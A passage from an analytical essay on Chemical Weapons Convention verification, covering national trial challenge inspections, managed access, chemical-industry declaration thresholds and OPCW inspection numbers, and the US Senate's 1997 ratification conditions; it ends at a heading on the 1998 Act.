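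Cooper also claimed that the inspectors' free choice "to all intents and purposes precluded" chemical weapons in any of the zones. This is too strong. If an owner hides weapons in *k* of 40 zones and inspectors pick eight at random, the chance that they miss every guilty zone is C(40 − *k*, 8) / C(40, 8), where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n*. The chance of catching the owner therefore depends heavily on how much space the weapons need:

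| Zones with weapons, out of 40 | Chance that inspectors enter at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 92% |

Good intelligence would improve these odds, because inspectors would not choose at random. Even a one-in-five risk might deter a cautious government. But the method works much better against a large stockpile or a production line than against a single laboratory.

### Walker's lessons

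John R. Walker joined the Foreign Office's arms control research unit in 1985 and headed it from 2014 to 2020, according to the biographical note to Walker (2022), *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*. At the Monterey workshop in 2002 he summarised the lessons of the British trials. His central claim was that "no building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided", though he added that access should have limits and that staff must prepare the site carefully.

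The two nuclear sites are good evidence for this, since few buildings are more secret. But "some form of access" could mean only a look from the doorway. Walker's claim is about what a host can safely show, not whether inspectors would learn enough from it, which depends on the building and the accusation.

Most of his other advice to hosts concerned credibility. Staff who don't know an answer should find out before replying, because a wrong answer looks like a lie. Hosts should open everything that isn't secret, meet the inspectors twice a day to settle problems, and use the paperwork that domestic law already requires. But when hosts in the trials seemed too helpful, the inspectors suspected that someone was steering them.

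Walker thought inspectors should look for anomalies, follow records from one document to the next and find independent support for whatever the host tells them. He warned them against letting the use of equipment dominate the mission. In both lists he stressed, as Cooper had, the personal side of an inspection, including tension between the two teams.

Cooper's article shows that much of the burden on the host comes from preparation. A host can be relaxed about an inspection only if it has decided beforehand, for every sensitive site, the least it must hide and the order in which it will make concessions. Its first offer can be restrictive and may be enough. If it isn't, the host concedes more step by step, up to a limit it has already chosen. Preparing this way takes staff time at many sites that inspectors may never visit, but it lets a government decide calmly what to protect.

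### A worked example

Suppose a government makes secret warhead components in a closed building, and another state alleges that workers there fill artillery shells with sarin. The allegation is false, but the government cannot reveal what the building makes. The methods that Britain and others tried suggest how it might answer the accusation.

1. Before any request arrives, the staff decide what must stay secret, such as the shape of the components, the materials and the rate of production. They draw up a plan of the building in 40 zones and rehearse covering the equipment.

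2. When the inspectors arrive, the site manager tells them that the building does secret defence work and that they cannot have unrestricted access. The manager then offers them any eight zones. This admits that there is a secret without describing it.

3. The inspectors first look around the rest of the site. Filling shells with nerve agent is dangerous work, so they look for protective clothing, decontamination equipment, unusual treatment of liquid waste and medical supplies for poisoning.

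4. They choose their eight zones, and wait while staff cover the components. Nobody can carry shells out in the meantime, because the inspectors check people leaving. Inside, they find no filling equipment, and every covered object is smaller than a shell.

5. One zone contains a large crate that could hold shells. The staff will not open it, so they offer a measurement instead, for example an ultrasonic test for liquid.

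6. The inspectors compare what they have seen with records of water, energy and chemical purchases. If the records fit, they can report that they found nothing to support the allegation.

The fifth step is the hardest, because an X-ray or neutron reading that shows a warhead contains no sarin could also reveal how the warhead works. The UK government (2010) later described a possible remedy, an "information barrier" that it was developing with a state without nuclear weapons. The barrier takes the data from a measuring device, compares them with criteria fixed beforehand and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail, so they have to trust the equipment.

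The inspectors leave without knowing what the building makes, but with good reason to think it does not fill shells. That reason would be much weaker if the accusation were that chemists there were developing a new agent a few grams at a time, because any cover could hide a flask and the 32 zones the inspectors did not enter would matter much more. The owner would have to offer other evidence, such as chemical samples from drains and benches, which might reveal other secrets.

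### Trials in other countries

France ran its first trial on 6 and 7 June 1990 at an army ammunition depot that it described as "not particularly sensitive", according to the chronology printed with Cooper's article. The trial was therefore much less demanding than the British ones, and it did not show whether France could take inspectors round a nuclear site. According to the same chronology, the main conclusion of France's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) was that more trials were necessary.

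West Germany had held a trial inspection at an air force ammunition depot of about 150 hectares in August 1989. According to the Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990), the team consisted of two chemical weapons specialists, an expert on how depots work and two safety experts, and an officer played the role of the requesting state's observer. The depot had a few days' notice. The team questioned the commander, toured the site by bus and then walked through the medical station, workshops, stores and scrapyard. The escort refused to answer questions about guards and manpower, calling them irrelevant.

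The inspectors spent little time on the ammunition. They found that secondary indicators, such as the staff's clothing, their attitude to personal safety and the lack of rescue facilities, gave an "unexpectedly clear" picture before they reached the bunkers. They stopped after about six hours, when they no longer expected to learn anything significant. The German officials concluded that such an inspection could dispel suspicion "with sufficient certainty" and without revealing sensitive information.

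Their evidence does not fully support that confidence. Some of the ammunition was in sealed containers, which the inspectors could not examine without breaking the seals. The officials thought mobile equipment and simple sampling would settle such cases, but the team's experts only explained the equipment, and the report recommends a practical trial of it. The German officials also wanted more access than the British had given at their nuclear sites. They proposed that, where doubt remained, the host should have to admit inspectors to areas it regarded as sensitive, after covering papers and classified components.

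By August 1990 the Soviet Union, East Germany, the Netherlands and Czechoslovakia had also reported on trial inspections, the Soviet one at a military facility (Conference on Disarmament, 1990). In their chemical weapons agreement of 1 June 1990, which the Conference on Disarmament circulated, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to hold trial challenge inspections at each other's undeclared sites. Several governments therefore had some practical idea of what they were accepting by the time the treaty was complete.

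### Whether managed access helps a violator

These trials tested secrecy better than detection. The British hosts protected real nuclear secrets, at one site from an inspector who knew what to look for. But the inspectors and hosts worked for the same government, which chose the sites and could call off the exercise. A hostile team might have tried harder to learn the secrets. Britain partly addressed this by holding two practice inspections jointly with Germany, whose report of February 1991 appears in the CBW Events catalogue *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*. The trials also used smaller teams than a real inspection of a large complex, which could need thirty inspectors or more, and larger teams are harder to escort.

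There is less evidence on whether inspectors would detect a violation. Cooper describes no exercise in which the hosts hid a simulated chemical weapon and tried to keep the team from finding it, and the West German depot had no violation to find either. A trial at a compliant site can show that inspectors will clear an honest host, but not how often they would also clear one that was cheating.

A violator can use every method that protects an honest host. It can cover a chemical reactor as easily as a warhead, divide a building so that the zone holding the evidence is small, and cite national security when inspectors ask to look closer. Its duty to offer an alternative is a weak safeguard, because the inspectors cannot force it to offer a good one.

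Defenders of managed access reply that a refusal, or a gap the host cannot explain, is itself evidence. Tucker thinks inspectors are unlikely to find a "smoking gun" such as filled munitions, but may find a pattern of anomalies that strongly indicates a violation. A violator has to keep its records, waste, medical stores and staff consistent with a false story while inspectors compare them. The West German team found that even the commander's answers to rapid questions could be a first sign of concealment.

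A refusal is stronger evidence of a violation when honest hosts rarely refuse. Suppose nine violators in ten would keep inspectors out of a building altogether. If one honest host in ten would do the same, a refusal multiplies the odds of a violation by nine. If half of honest hosts would refuse, it multiplies them by less than two. Walker's claim therefore matters for detection as well as for secrecy. The more governments learn to offer some access to their most secret buildings, the harder it is for a violator to explain a refusal as ordinary caution.

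But a clever violator would offer partial access, as an honest host would, rather than refuse it, so inspectors would learn little from the offer. Anomalies are also less reliable evidence than they seem, because honest sites have missing records and nervous staff. In the British trials, inspectors became suspicious of innocent hosts who resisted and of those who were too helpful.

Managed access probably weakens detection compared with free entry, especially of small, well-hidden work. The loss is smaller for large violations, because a stockpile or factory leaves traces in many places and a host can't cover all of them. Trials with a hidden simulated weapon, in which the inspectors didn't know whether there was one, would have shown how large the loss is.

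## The chemical industry and routine inspections

Routine inspections fall mostly on private companies, which make no weapons and have trade secrets to lose. Britain, France and West Germany had rehearsed challenge inspections at their own governments' sites, where the state owned the secrets at risk. Most arms treaties affect only a government and its contractors, but this one also affects makers of cars, paint, paper, pesticides and medicines, and even of ballpoint pens, according to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* gives an estimate of about 2,000 affected companies.

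In the United States, chemical industry associations lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty, although the companies they represented might have been expected to fight it. John Mugger, a senior figure in the Chemical Manufacturers Association, said in March 1997 that every senator he visited "acts surprised" to find the industry behind the treaty (Remillard, 1997, *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*).

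### Industry joins the negotiations

Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, dates the change in the industry's position to the years when the talks gained momentum. Iraq's use of gas in its war with Iran had increased the pressure for a ban, and relations between Washington and Moscow were improving. The main Western industry associations then declared their support in principle, on condition that the treaty protected confidential business information such as details of a manufacturing process. Their representatives began to meet the negotiators regularly in Geneva.

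In September 1989 Australia hosted a conference of governments and chemical companies in Canberra, where protecting business secrets was a central subject. Many industry associations confirmed their support for the treaty and offered to monitor and regulate themselves to help bring it about. That offer was easy to make, since a firm that monitors itself doesn't have to let anyone in, but they also discussed inspection by outsiders. In June 1991 the major associations gave the Geneva delegations a joint set of proposals for verifying that plants were not making chemical weapons.

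The Chemical Manufacturers Association represented 193 companies with more than 90 per cent of American capacity for basic chemicals. By the time of the Senate debate it had supported the treaty for more than a decade, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Its president, Fred Webber, told senators that the industry had begun with many of the same worries as the treaty's critics. He said it had then helped to write the rules on inspections and record-keeping and put them through "live-fire tests over and over again", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*. Webber was trying to win votes, so his description of the tests deserves some caution. Greco, drawing on reports of national trial inspections, gives a more modest account, in which several of the reports concluded that inspectors and plant staff could settle confidentiality problems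 quickly if they cooperated.

The treaty is better evidence of the industry's influence, because its terms can be compared with what companies and governments wanted in 1991. The industry strongly favoured facility agreements, which settle in advance how inspectors will work at a particular plant. Sweden thought these too expensive and proposed inspecting far more plants without them. The final text requires them at plants that handle the riskier Schedule 2 chemicals, unless the inspected state and the OPCW both consider them unnecessary. At plants making the bulk chemicals of Schedule 3, the OPCW draws one up only if the inspected state asks.

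The treaty's 1991 draft covered only a small fraction of chemical plants, so Germany and Britain proposed extra inspections. The European industry federation, CEFIC, wanted these limited to checking that a plant was not making Schedule 1 chemicals such as nerve agents, while most Western governments wanted them to cover the other schedules too. The industry lost on which plants could be inspected, since the treaty includes even those that handle no listed chemicals, but it largely got the narrow purpose it wanted. Inspections of these plants, and of Schedule 3 plants, aim in particular to verify that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present, though inspectors may also sample for other scheduled chemicals that the plant has not declared.

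### Why firms had reason to agree

The ban took almost nothing from these companies, because they did not sell chemical weapons, but they stood to lose secrecy and staff time to inspections. Many were already closely supervised by officials for their effects on health and the environment, so they were used to inspectors, though not to ones from an international body.

Reputation probably mattered to chemical companies too. American companies had made Agent Orange, the herbicide that US forces sprayed in Vietnam, and several scandals in the 1970s and 1980s had damaged the industry's public image. Backing a ban on poison gas was a way to repair it, and inspections let an honest company show that it was not making weapons. On a page about its partnership with the OPCW, the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) calls its support a natural extension of Responsible Care, the industry's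 own conduct programme, and describes the industry as a partner in the negotiations as well as a subject of inspection. This is the industry's preferred account, but a body that had persuaded its members to adopt Responsible Care had an obvious interest in the treaty's success.

Reputation explains why chemical companies supported a ban better than it explains why they accepted particular inspection rules. They accepted the rules mainly to gain influence over them. After Moscow accepted mandatory inspections in 1987, a treaty that opened private plants became much more likely, whether or not the industry wanted one. Companies that took part in the negotiations could limit what inspectors saw. A 1996 Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism*, argued that the Chemical Manufacturers Association backed ratification because the industry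 had been involved closely enough to protect its interests.

### What companies must declare

Few companies deal with Schedule 1 chemicals, because the treaty allows almost no trade in them. A member state may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection against gas. It must make most of this at a single small plant, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres. Other approved facilities may make up to 10 kilograms a year each, and a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medical purposes need not declare it.

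The treaty sets two thresholds for ordinary industry. The government must declare any site above the lower threshold to the OPCW every year, and inspectors may visit any site above the higher one. The table gives both thresholds, from the OPCW's text of the Verification Annex.

| Chemicals | Declare above, per year | Inspect above, per year | Notice | Longest visit* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk (the incapacitating agent BZ) | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours | 96 hours |
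| Other chemicals in Schedule 2, part A | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unlisted organic chemicals, whole site | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| An unlisted organic chemical with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, one plant | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

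*Unless the inspected state agrees to more.

The last two rows cover what the treaty calls "other chemical production facilities". These plants handle no listed chemical but may have equipment that could make one. The treaty singles out phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine because those elements occur in nerve agents and mustard gas. A plant that already works with them may be easier to convert. The treaty leaves out sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons.

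The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to plants that produce, process or consume a listed chemical, while for the other classes only production counts. A plastics company that buys 500 tonnes of phosgene therefore declares nothing under Schedule 3, although its supplier does.

These rules spare most small businesses. During the Senate debate, opponents claimed that the National Federation of Independent Business was against the treaty. Dan Danner, the group's vice-president, called this "100% incorrect" and said he now believed its members would not be affected, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*.

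### A plant just above a threshold

Suppose an ink maker that has never used thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor, plans to use 11 tonnes of it as a solvent in 2027. The chemical is in part B of Schedule 2, so the plant will exceed the 10-tonne threshold for inspection.

The company's government must declare the plan at least 60 days before the year begins, so by 2 November 2026. The declaration gives the plant's owner, address and main activities, the quantity of the chemical it expects to use and the type of product. The government must also declare whether the equipment is dedicated to one purpose or can switch between several. If other members ask, the Secretariat sends them a list with the owner, location, activities and name of the chemical, but not the quantities, which a competitor would most like to know.

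The Secretariat then has a year to make a first inspection, and gives 48 hours' notice before its team arrives. The team checks whether any Schedule 1 chemicals are present, whether the thiodiglycol is being used as declared, and whether any of it has been diverted.

The third check is mostly bookkeeping. Suppose the delivery notes show 11.2 tonnes of thiodiglycol, the production records show 10.6 tonnes in finished ink, the waste records show 0.2 tonnes, and inspectors find 0.4 tonnes in storage. The last three figures add up to the first, so nothing is missing. If the ink accounted for only 9 tonnes, 1.6 tonnes would be missing, and the company would have to explain where it went. The inspectors need to know how much thiodiglycol goes into the ink, but they have no reason to ask about the pigments.

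During this first visit the two sides draft a facility agreement, which they should conclude within 90 days. Later visits depend on how risky the Secretariat considers the plant. If demand falls and the company uses only 6 tonnes a year from 2028, inspectors may still come until the end of 2030, because the rule covers the previous three calendar years.

If the company had used 900 kilograms a year from the start, its government would have had nothing to declare. The same would have been true if the company had made 11 tonnes of phosgene, because the Schedule 3 threshold is 30 tonnes.

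### Limits on visits and on what inspectors keep

Besides the limit of two routine visits a year to any one site, the treaty caps visits to each country's Schedule 3 plants and other chemical production facilities combined. A state need not accept more visits a year than three plus 5 per cent of the sites it has declared in those two classes, and never more than 20. Schedule 2 plants have no such national limit.

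The cap favours countries with large chemical industries. The last column of the table is calculated on the assumption that the OPCW makes every visit the cap allows and that each site is equally likely to get one.

| Sites declared in the two classes | Most visits a year | Share of sites visited in a year | Chance that a given site gets a visit within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 97% |
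| 100 | 8 | 8% | 57% |
| 340 | 20 | 6% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 18% |

The manager of a large unlisted plant in a major industrial country may therefore never face an inspection. The industry would probably not have supported the treaty so warmly if every plant had been subject to inspection every year.

When inspectors come, the Confidentiality Annex governs what they may learn and keep. They may ask only for information they need, and may not record things they notice by accident that are unrelated to the treaty. Each inspector signs a secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after leaving the job, but the duty not to disclose confidential information has no end date. Photographs and plans that inspectors need only for one plant can be kept locked up there. The inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance.

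When a state complains of a leak, the Director-General must investigate, and in a serious case can lift the offender's immunity from prosecution. But the annex frees the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, so a company whose secret process leaked to a competitor could not recover its losses from the organisation. The company would also need its government to make the complaint.

The annex also gives the state, not the company, the right to label information confidential. Greco noted that the 1991 draft did not mention proposals from companies, and suggested that governments take them into account where necessary. Companies therefore depend on how well their government represents them, which may be one reason the associations worked so hard at the national level as well as in Geneva.

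They had a reassuring precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency. It had long inspected civil nuclear plants, and the few cases of alleged misconduct by its staff had not been very significant. But Greco concluded from the same record that people worried less about leaks than about whether the agency could warn of nuclear proliferation in time. He thought that too much secrecy could weaken the confidence inspections are meant to create.

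### The price of staying out

The treaty also made it costly for a country with a chemical industry to stay out. Members may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members. Since April 2000, three years after the treaty entered into force, they have also been allowed to buy and sell Schedule 2 chemicals only among themselves. Members may still sell Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members, but only if the buyer's government certifies what the chemicals are for, who will use them and that nobody will pass them on.

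If the United States had not joined the convention, a German company could not have traded Schedule 2 chemicals with an American one after April 2000. American companies buying Schedule 3 chemicals would have needed a certificate from the US government for each supplier in a member state. Their competitors in member states would have faced neither restriction.

Webber put the industry's exports at $60 billion and warned in a letter that American companies stood to lose "hundreds of millions in overseas sales" if the country did not act, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Even $900 million would have been 1.5 per cent of those exports. The loss would have been heavy for companies that specialised in Schedule 2 chemicals but small for the industry as a whole, so the trade rules alone don't explain why nearly all of it supported the treaty.

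The timing also supports this. The associations began to cooperate in the 1980s, before the treaty existed. The trade rules matter more in the last stage, after other governments had decided to join. By then, a country that refused would have lost trade, and plants in member countries would still have been inspected, including those owned by American companies. This gave the industry a strong reason to press the Senate to approve the treaty. The Senate approved it in April 1997.

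The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 260 or so members were typically small businesses, also supported ratification. So did the associations of the pharmaceutical and biotechnology industries, although drug companies later opposed inspections under the biological weapons treaty.

### How many inspections take place

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year. The number fell during the pandemic and has not yet fully recovered. The target was 200 for 2024 (OPCW, 2024) and the same for 2025. In November 2025, member states approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025).

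India objected to the lower figure. In a statement on the *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), it argued that 241 had been the practice until a few years earlier, so returning to it should not count as an increase. India suggested using funds left over from 2024 if money ran short. Britain welcomed the planned return to 241 and called industry verification a "cornerstone of the Convention" in its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*.

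The OPCW may not carry out all of these plans. According to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), the Director-General said in November 2026 that the Secretariat's divisions had been asked to pause operational activities from 1 December because members had not paid about a quarter of the year's budget. Any industry visits scheduled for December may have to wait.

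In both 2024 and 2025, 130 of the 200 planned inspections were for other chemical production facilities, which handle no listed chemicals, and the remaining 70 were for the three schedules together. The mix of sites visited during part of a year can be quite different. In the first months of 2024, inspectors went to four Schedule 1 facilities, 14 Schedule 2 sites and 12 other facilities, in 13 countries.

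### Whether inspectors visit the right plants

Two-thirds of the visits go to plants without listed chemicals, so inspectors could be criticized for looking in the wrong places. Schedule 2 sites hold precursors of chemical weapons, and in 2024 the member states were discussing a backlog of inspections there. An unlisted plant may be a huge installation that makes one solvent around the clock and would be very hard to convert to weapons production.

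The tonnage thresholds make this worse. A site that makes 5,000 tonnes of a simple solvent and nothing else is open to inspection. A small, flexible plant that makes 150 tonnes of a phosphorus compound and nothing else must be declared but gets no routine visits, although it would probably be more useful to a weapons programme. The country caps also shift visits towards states with few plants, where the OPCW can inspect a much larger share of them, whether or not those plants are more dangerous.

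One argument against concentrating OPCW inspections on sites with listed chemicals is that a government planning to cheat would avoid those sites. An ordinary pesticide factory with similar equipment would then be an attractive place to make nerve agent. Negotiators already had this worry in 1991. Greco reported a growing view that the draft convention prescribed costly and highly intrusive inspections for a few plants while leaving most of the industry unseen.

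Counting visits also understates the attention that Schedule 2 sites receive. Apart from Schedule 1 facilities, they are the only class in this system in which every site above the threshold must have an initial inspection and then further ones. A visit can also last four times as long. If every visit in early 2024 had lasted the maximum time, the 14 to Schedule 2 sites would have taken 1,344 hours and the 12 to other facilities 288 hours.

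Random selection is also politically useful, because neither a plant's operators nor its government has reason to feel accused when a computer picks the plant. Greco thought such a system would make it easier for inspectors and plant staff to cooperate than Britain's proposed national quotas of visits would. If the Secretariat chose only the plants it found suspicious, each routine visit would start to resemble a challenge inspection.

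These are good reasons to visit unlisted plants, but not to choose them with so little regard for what they could make. The treaty lets the Secretariat take a plant's characteristics into account in the random selection, but governments tell it very little about them. For a Schedule 2 plant, governments must declare whether the equipment is dedicated or multi-purpose. For an unlisted site, they give only its owner, address and main activities, the approximate number of plants, and broad ranges of output. Requiring governments to declare which of these sites have multi-purpose equipment would help inspectors choose better without adding visits.

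## The United States Senate's conditions, 1997–1998

Despite the chemical industry's support, many senators objected to the kind of inspections their own government had proposed in Geneva. Under the US Constitution, a president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent. The Senate consented in April 1997 but attached 28 conditions. In 1998 Congress passed a law that lets the President refuse an inspection, a right that American negotiators had sought in 1991 but failed to get into the treaty.

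### From signature to consent

The United States signed on 13 January 1993, and President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate that November, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. Claiborne Pell, the Democrat who then chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, held nine hearings in 1994. In April 1996 the committee voted 12 to 6 to approve a resolution of consent, over the opposition of its Republican chairman, Jesse Helms. The full Senate was to vote on 12 September.

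The night before, Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, wrote to Republican senators that he had serious problems with the treaty. Opponents already had at least 25 of the 34 votes they needed to block it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Shelves Vote on Chemical Arms*, and Clinton had the vote called off. According to the Federalist Society's newsletter (1996), written for conservative lawyers, the causes included Republicans' wish to deny Clinton a diplomatic victory in an election year, the administration's poor work on the implementing law, and doubts about whether the treaty was constitutional.

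By the end of October 1996, 65 states had ratified, so the treaty would enter into force on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. In January 1997 Helms wrote to the Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, that he still opposed the treaty as it stood (*Letter from Helms to Lott*, 1997). Clinton and Lott nevertheless set up talks. White House officials spent 30 hours with a group of nine senators, and Helms and the senior Democrat on his committee, Joseph Biden, led another 28 hours of meetings. On 15 April Biden sent every senator a list of 23 agreed conditions, which Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997) reprints. Two days later the two sides had agreed on 28, and the Senate set a date for the vote.

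Helms's resolution contained five more conditions, which the administration rejected. *Senate Gives Advice and Consent; U.S. Becomes Original CWC Party* (Leklem, 1997) calls them "killer" conditions because most would have prevented Clinton from ratifying in time. They would have made the United States wait for Russia, and for China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria. They would also have required high confidence that the CIA could detect a violation involving one ton of agent, barred inspectors from states that sponsor terrorism, and demanded changes to two of the treaty's articles. Biden moved to strike each one, and the Senate did so by majority votes.

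On 24 April the Senate consented by 74 votes to 26. All 45 Democrats and 29 Republicans voted in favour, and the other 26 Republicans voted against, according to the National Center for Public Policy Research's *How Each Senator Voted on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997). Clinton ratified the next day.

### Rogue states, cheating and deterrence

Helms told his committee that the treaty was "not global", "not verifiable" and "not constitutional", and that it would not work. The first charge was that the governments most likely to use poison gas would not join. The conservative campaigner Schlafly (1996) wrote in *Senate Should Reject the Chemical Weapons Convention* that Libya, Syria, Iraq and North Korea had not signed and that treaties would not deter them.

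Pell replied in the Congressional Record's *Deferral of Action on Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996) that waiting for such states gave them leverage over the United States. They would not feel threatened by an American refusal to join before they did, and without its main sponsor, the treaty would be weaker for years. Later events mostly support him. China joined in April 1997, Iran that November, Libya in 2004, Iraq in 2009 and Syria in 2013. North Korea still hasn't joined, so the condition on rogue states would have kept the United States out to this day. Membership doesn't guarantee compliance, however, and OPCW investigators found that Syria had used chemical weapons after it joined.

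Opponents also argued that members could cheat. Dick Cheney, a former Republican defence secretary, wrote to the committee that the treaty was likely to be "ineffective, unverifiable, and unenforceable". Three other former Republican defence secretaries, Donald Rumsfeld, James Schlesinger and Caspar Weinberger, testified against it (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Ratifies CWC*, 1997).

Supporters conceded part of this. Defence Secretary William Perry said that small-scale production would be extremely hard to detect, and even harder without the treaty. Pell accused Dole of confusing two standards. A treaty is "effectively verifiable" if the United States can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond, but Dole also wanted high confidence that American intelligence would detect violations. Pell said no CIA director could promise that, because a state can make chemical weapons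 in a small space with simple equipment.

General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the committee that the treaty was imperfect partly by design, "in order to protect our military interests", a point that opponents seldom answered. Stricter inspections would have caught more violators abroad but also exposed more secrets at American bases. Opponents wanted better detection abroad and more protection at home, but no treaty that applied equally to all its members could give them much of both.

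Another objection was that the United States was giving up a deterrent. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention: A Bad Deal for America* criticised President Bush for giving up, in 1991, the right to answer a gas attack with gas. Three former defence secretaries, Harold Brown, Elliot Richardson and Perry, replied that the United States had already decided to get rid of most of its chemical weapons, so it gained by making others do the same. Rejecting the treaty would not have brought the weapons back. The Senate addressed deterrence in Condition 8, which ordered a review of America's "negative security assurances", its promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. The condition implied that the threat of nuclear retaliation might have to partly replace chemical weapons as a deterrent.

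### Trade secrets

Senator Rod Grams, a Minnesota Republican, feared that Iranian inspectors would seek classified or confidential business information. He wanted the United States to refuse all inspectors from states that sponsor terrorism (Congressional Record, 1997). The treaty already let the United States reject individual inspectors, and Leklem notes that a blanket ban could have caused diplomatic confrontations. The Senate removed the ban from its conditions by 56 votes to 44 (Leklem).

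The administration answered concerns about trade secrets mostly by arguing that few companies would ever be inspected. In September 1996 the Commerce Secretary, Michael Kantor, and the head of the Small Business Administration, Philip Lader, wrote that 1,800 to 1,900 of the roughly 2,000 affected firms made only unlisted chemicals and would report just a range of output. Kantor and Lader expected very few challenge inspections and thought other states would direct them at military sites.

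### The dispute over searches

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and normally requires a warrant based on probable cause, meaning evidence that makes an offence likely. Courts also apply it to business premises, but less strictly than to homes. They let officials inspect a factory on an "administrative" warrant, which requires the government to show only that it chose the site under reasonable, neutral rules. A criminal search warrant requires evidence of a violation at that particular place.

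Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, told a Senate subcommittee that the treaty would allow searches without warrants. Pilon relied on an analysis by the law professor John Yoo, who also objected under the Appointments Clause, the constitutional rule on how federal officials take office. Yoo argued that only officials ultimately answerable to the American people may exercise federal power, so an inspector from The Hague could not search an American factory under American law. As a remedy, he suggested that Congress require a warrant from a federal judge before each search.

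Pilon thought that if Congress required warrants, other treaty members could claim similar exemptions and the inspections would become ineffective, but that without warrants Americans would lose their rights.

Richard Shiffrin of the Justice Department answered the search objection in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons Inspection Regime* (1996). The administration's draft law already required the owner's consent or a warrant, except in emergencies. A judge could issue an administrative warrant for routine visits to chemical plants, because the plants were heavily regulated and were selected under the treaty by neutral criteria. A challenge inspection of an undeclared site might require a criminal warrant. If the evidence was too weak for one, the inspection could not go ahead, but Shiffrin argued that the United States would still be complying,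 because the treaty lets a state take its constitutional rules on searches into account. David Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown University, also thought the treaty could withstand a constitutional challenge, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Shiffrin was right that the treaty does not force a choice between its terms and the Constitution, but he did not mention that a state limiting access on constitutional grounds must still offer inspectors another way to resolve their concern. If a judge refused a warrant and the government then did nothing more, the United States would be in breach. Pilon's worry that other states would imitate the United States is harder to answer, because a less scrupulous government could also claim constitutional obstacles, and the treaty gives inspectors no court in which to contest them.

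### What moved the deciding senators

With every Democrat in favour, the treaty needed 22 of the 55 Republicans and got 29. Lott's support mattered most. A Republican staff member told Leklem that it gave some first-term Republicans the leadership they needed to vote yes, though other staff thought Lott had helped more by letting the treaty reach the floor.

Lott announced in the last hours of the debate that he would support the treaty. He said he had listened to senior military commanders, past and present, and the country would be "marginally better off" with the treaty because of the information it would provide. He also worried about the credibility of the two presidents who had committed the country to it. He attached great weight to a letter Clinton had sent him that day about Articles X and XI, which concern help against chemical attack and trade in chemicals. Lott feared that other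 states would use these articles as cover for spreading weapons technology. Clinton wrote that if they did so in ways that endangered American security, he would "be prepared to withdraw from the treaty" after consulting Congress.

This commitment was weaker than the "ironclad" one Lott described. Clinton had promised only to be ready to withdraw, which Article XVI already gave him the right to do, although The Spokesman-Review's *Senate Approves Treaty To Ban Chemical War* reported a promise to withdraw. The letter probably did more to give Lott a public reason to vote yes than to restrain anyone.

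Dole, the most prominent Republican opponent of the treaty in 1996, had changed his mind the day before. At a White House event he said he would vote for it "because of the many improvements that have been agreed to". The administration also made concessions unrelated to chemical weapons, including merging the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency into the State Department.

The conditions did not win over every senator. Grams had promised to vote yes if all 33 stayed in the resolution, and warned that he would reconsider if the Senate struck any. He is not listed among the senators who voted yes.

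### The conditions on inspection

Most of the 28 conditions in the resolution (U.S. Senate (1997)) have little to do with inspectors visiting the United States. They deal with such things as reports to Congress, troops' protective equipment, tear gas and export controls. Several do bear on inspections:

- Condition 28 requires a warrant whenever an owner refuses entry. For a routine inspection an administrative warrant is enough, but a challenge inspection needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause.
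- Condition 18 forbids sending any sample collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory.
- Condition 16 punishes leaks. If an OPCW employee discloses an American company's secrets and causes it a loss, the Director-General has about nine months to lift that person's immunity. Otherwise the United States withholds half its annual contribution until he does so or the company is satisfied.
- Condition 13 concerns inspections elsewhere. If the President finds persuasive information that another member is violating the treaty in a way that threatens American security, he must urgently seek a challenge inspection there.

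The first three conditions were among the last that the two sides settled. They are not on Biden's list of 15 April but were in the resolution that went to the Senate two days later. The other two late additions were a $25 million limit on the annual American contribution and the condition on tear gas.

Condition 28, on warrants, went further than the Justice Department had thought necessary. Shiffrin had said that an administrative warrant would be enough for a challenge inspection at a plant the government had already declared, and that emergencies might justify a search without a warrant. Condition 28 allows neither. The difference matters because the treaty's allowance covers a state's constitutional obligations, but not stricter rules that the state chooses to impose.

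### The 1998 Act

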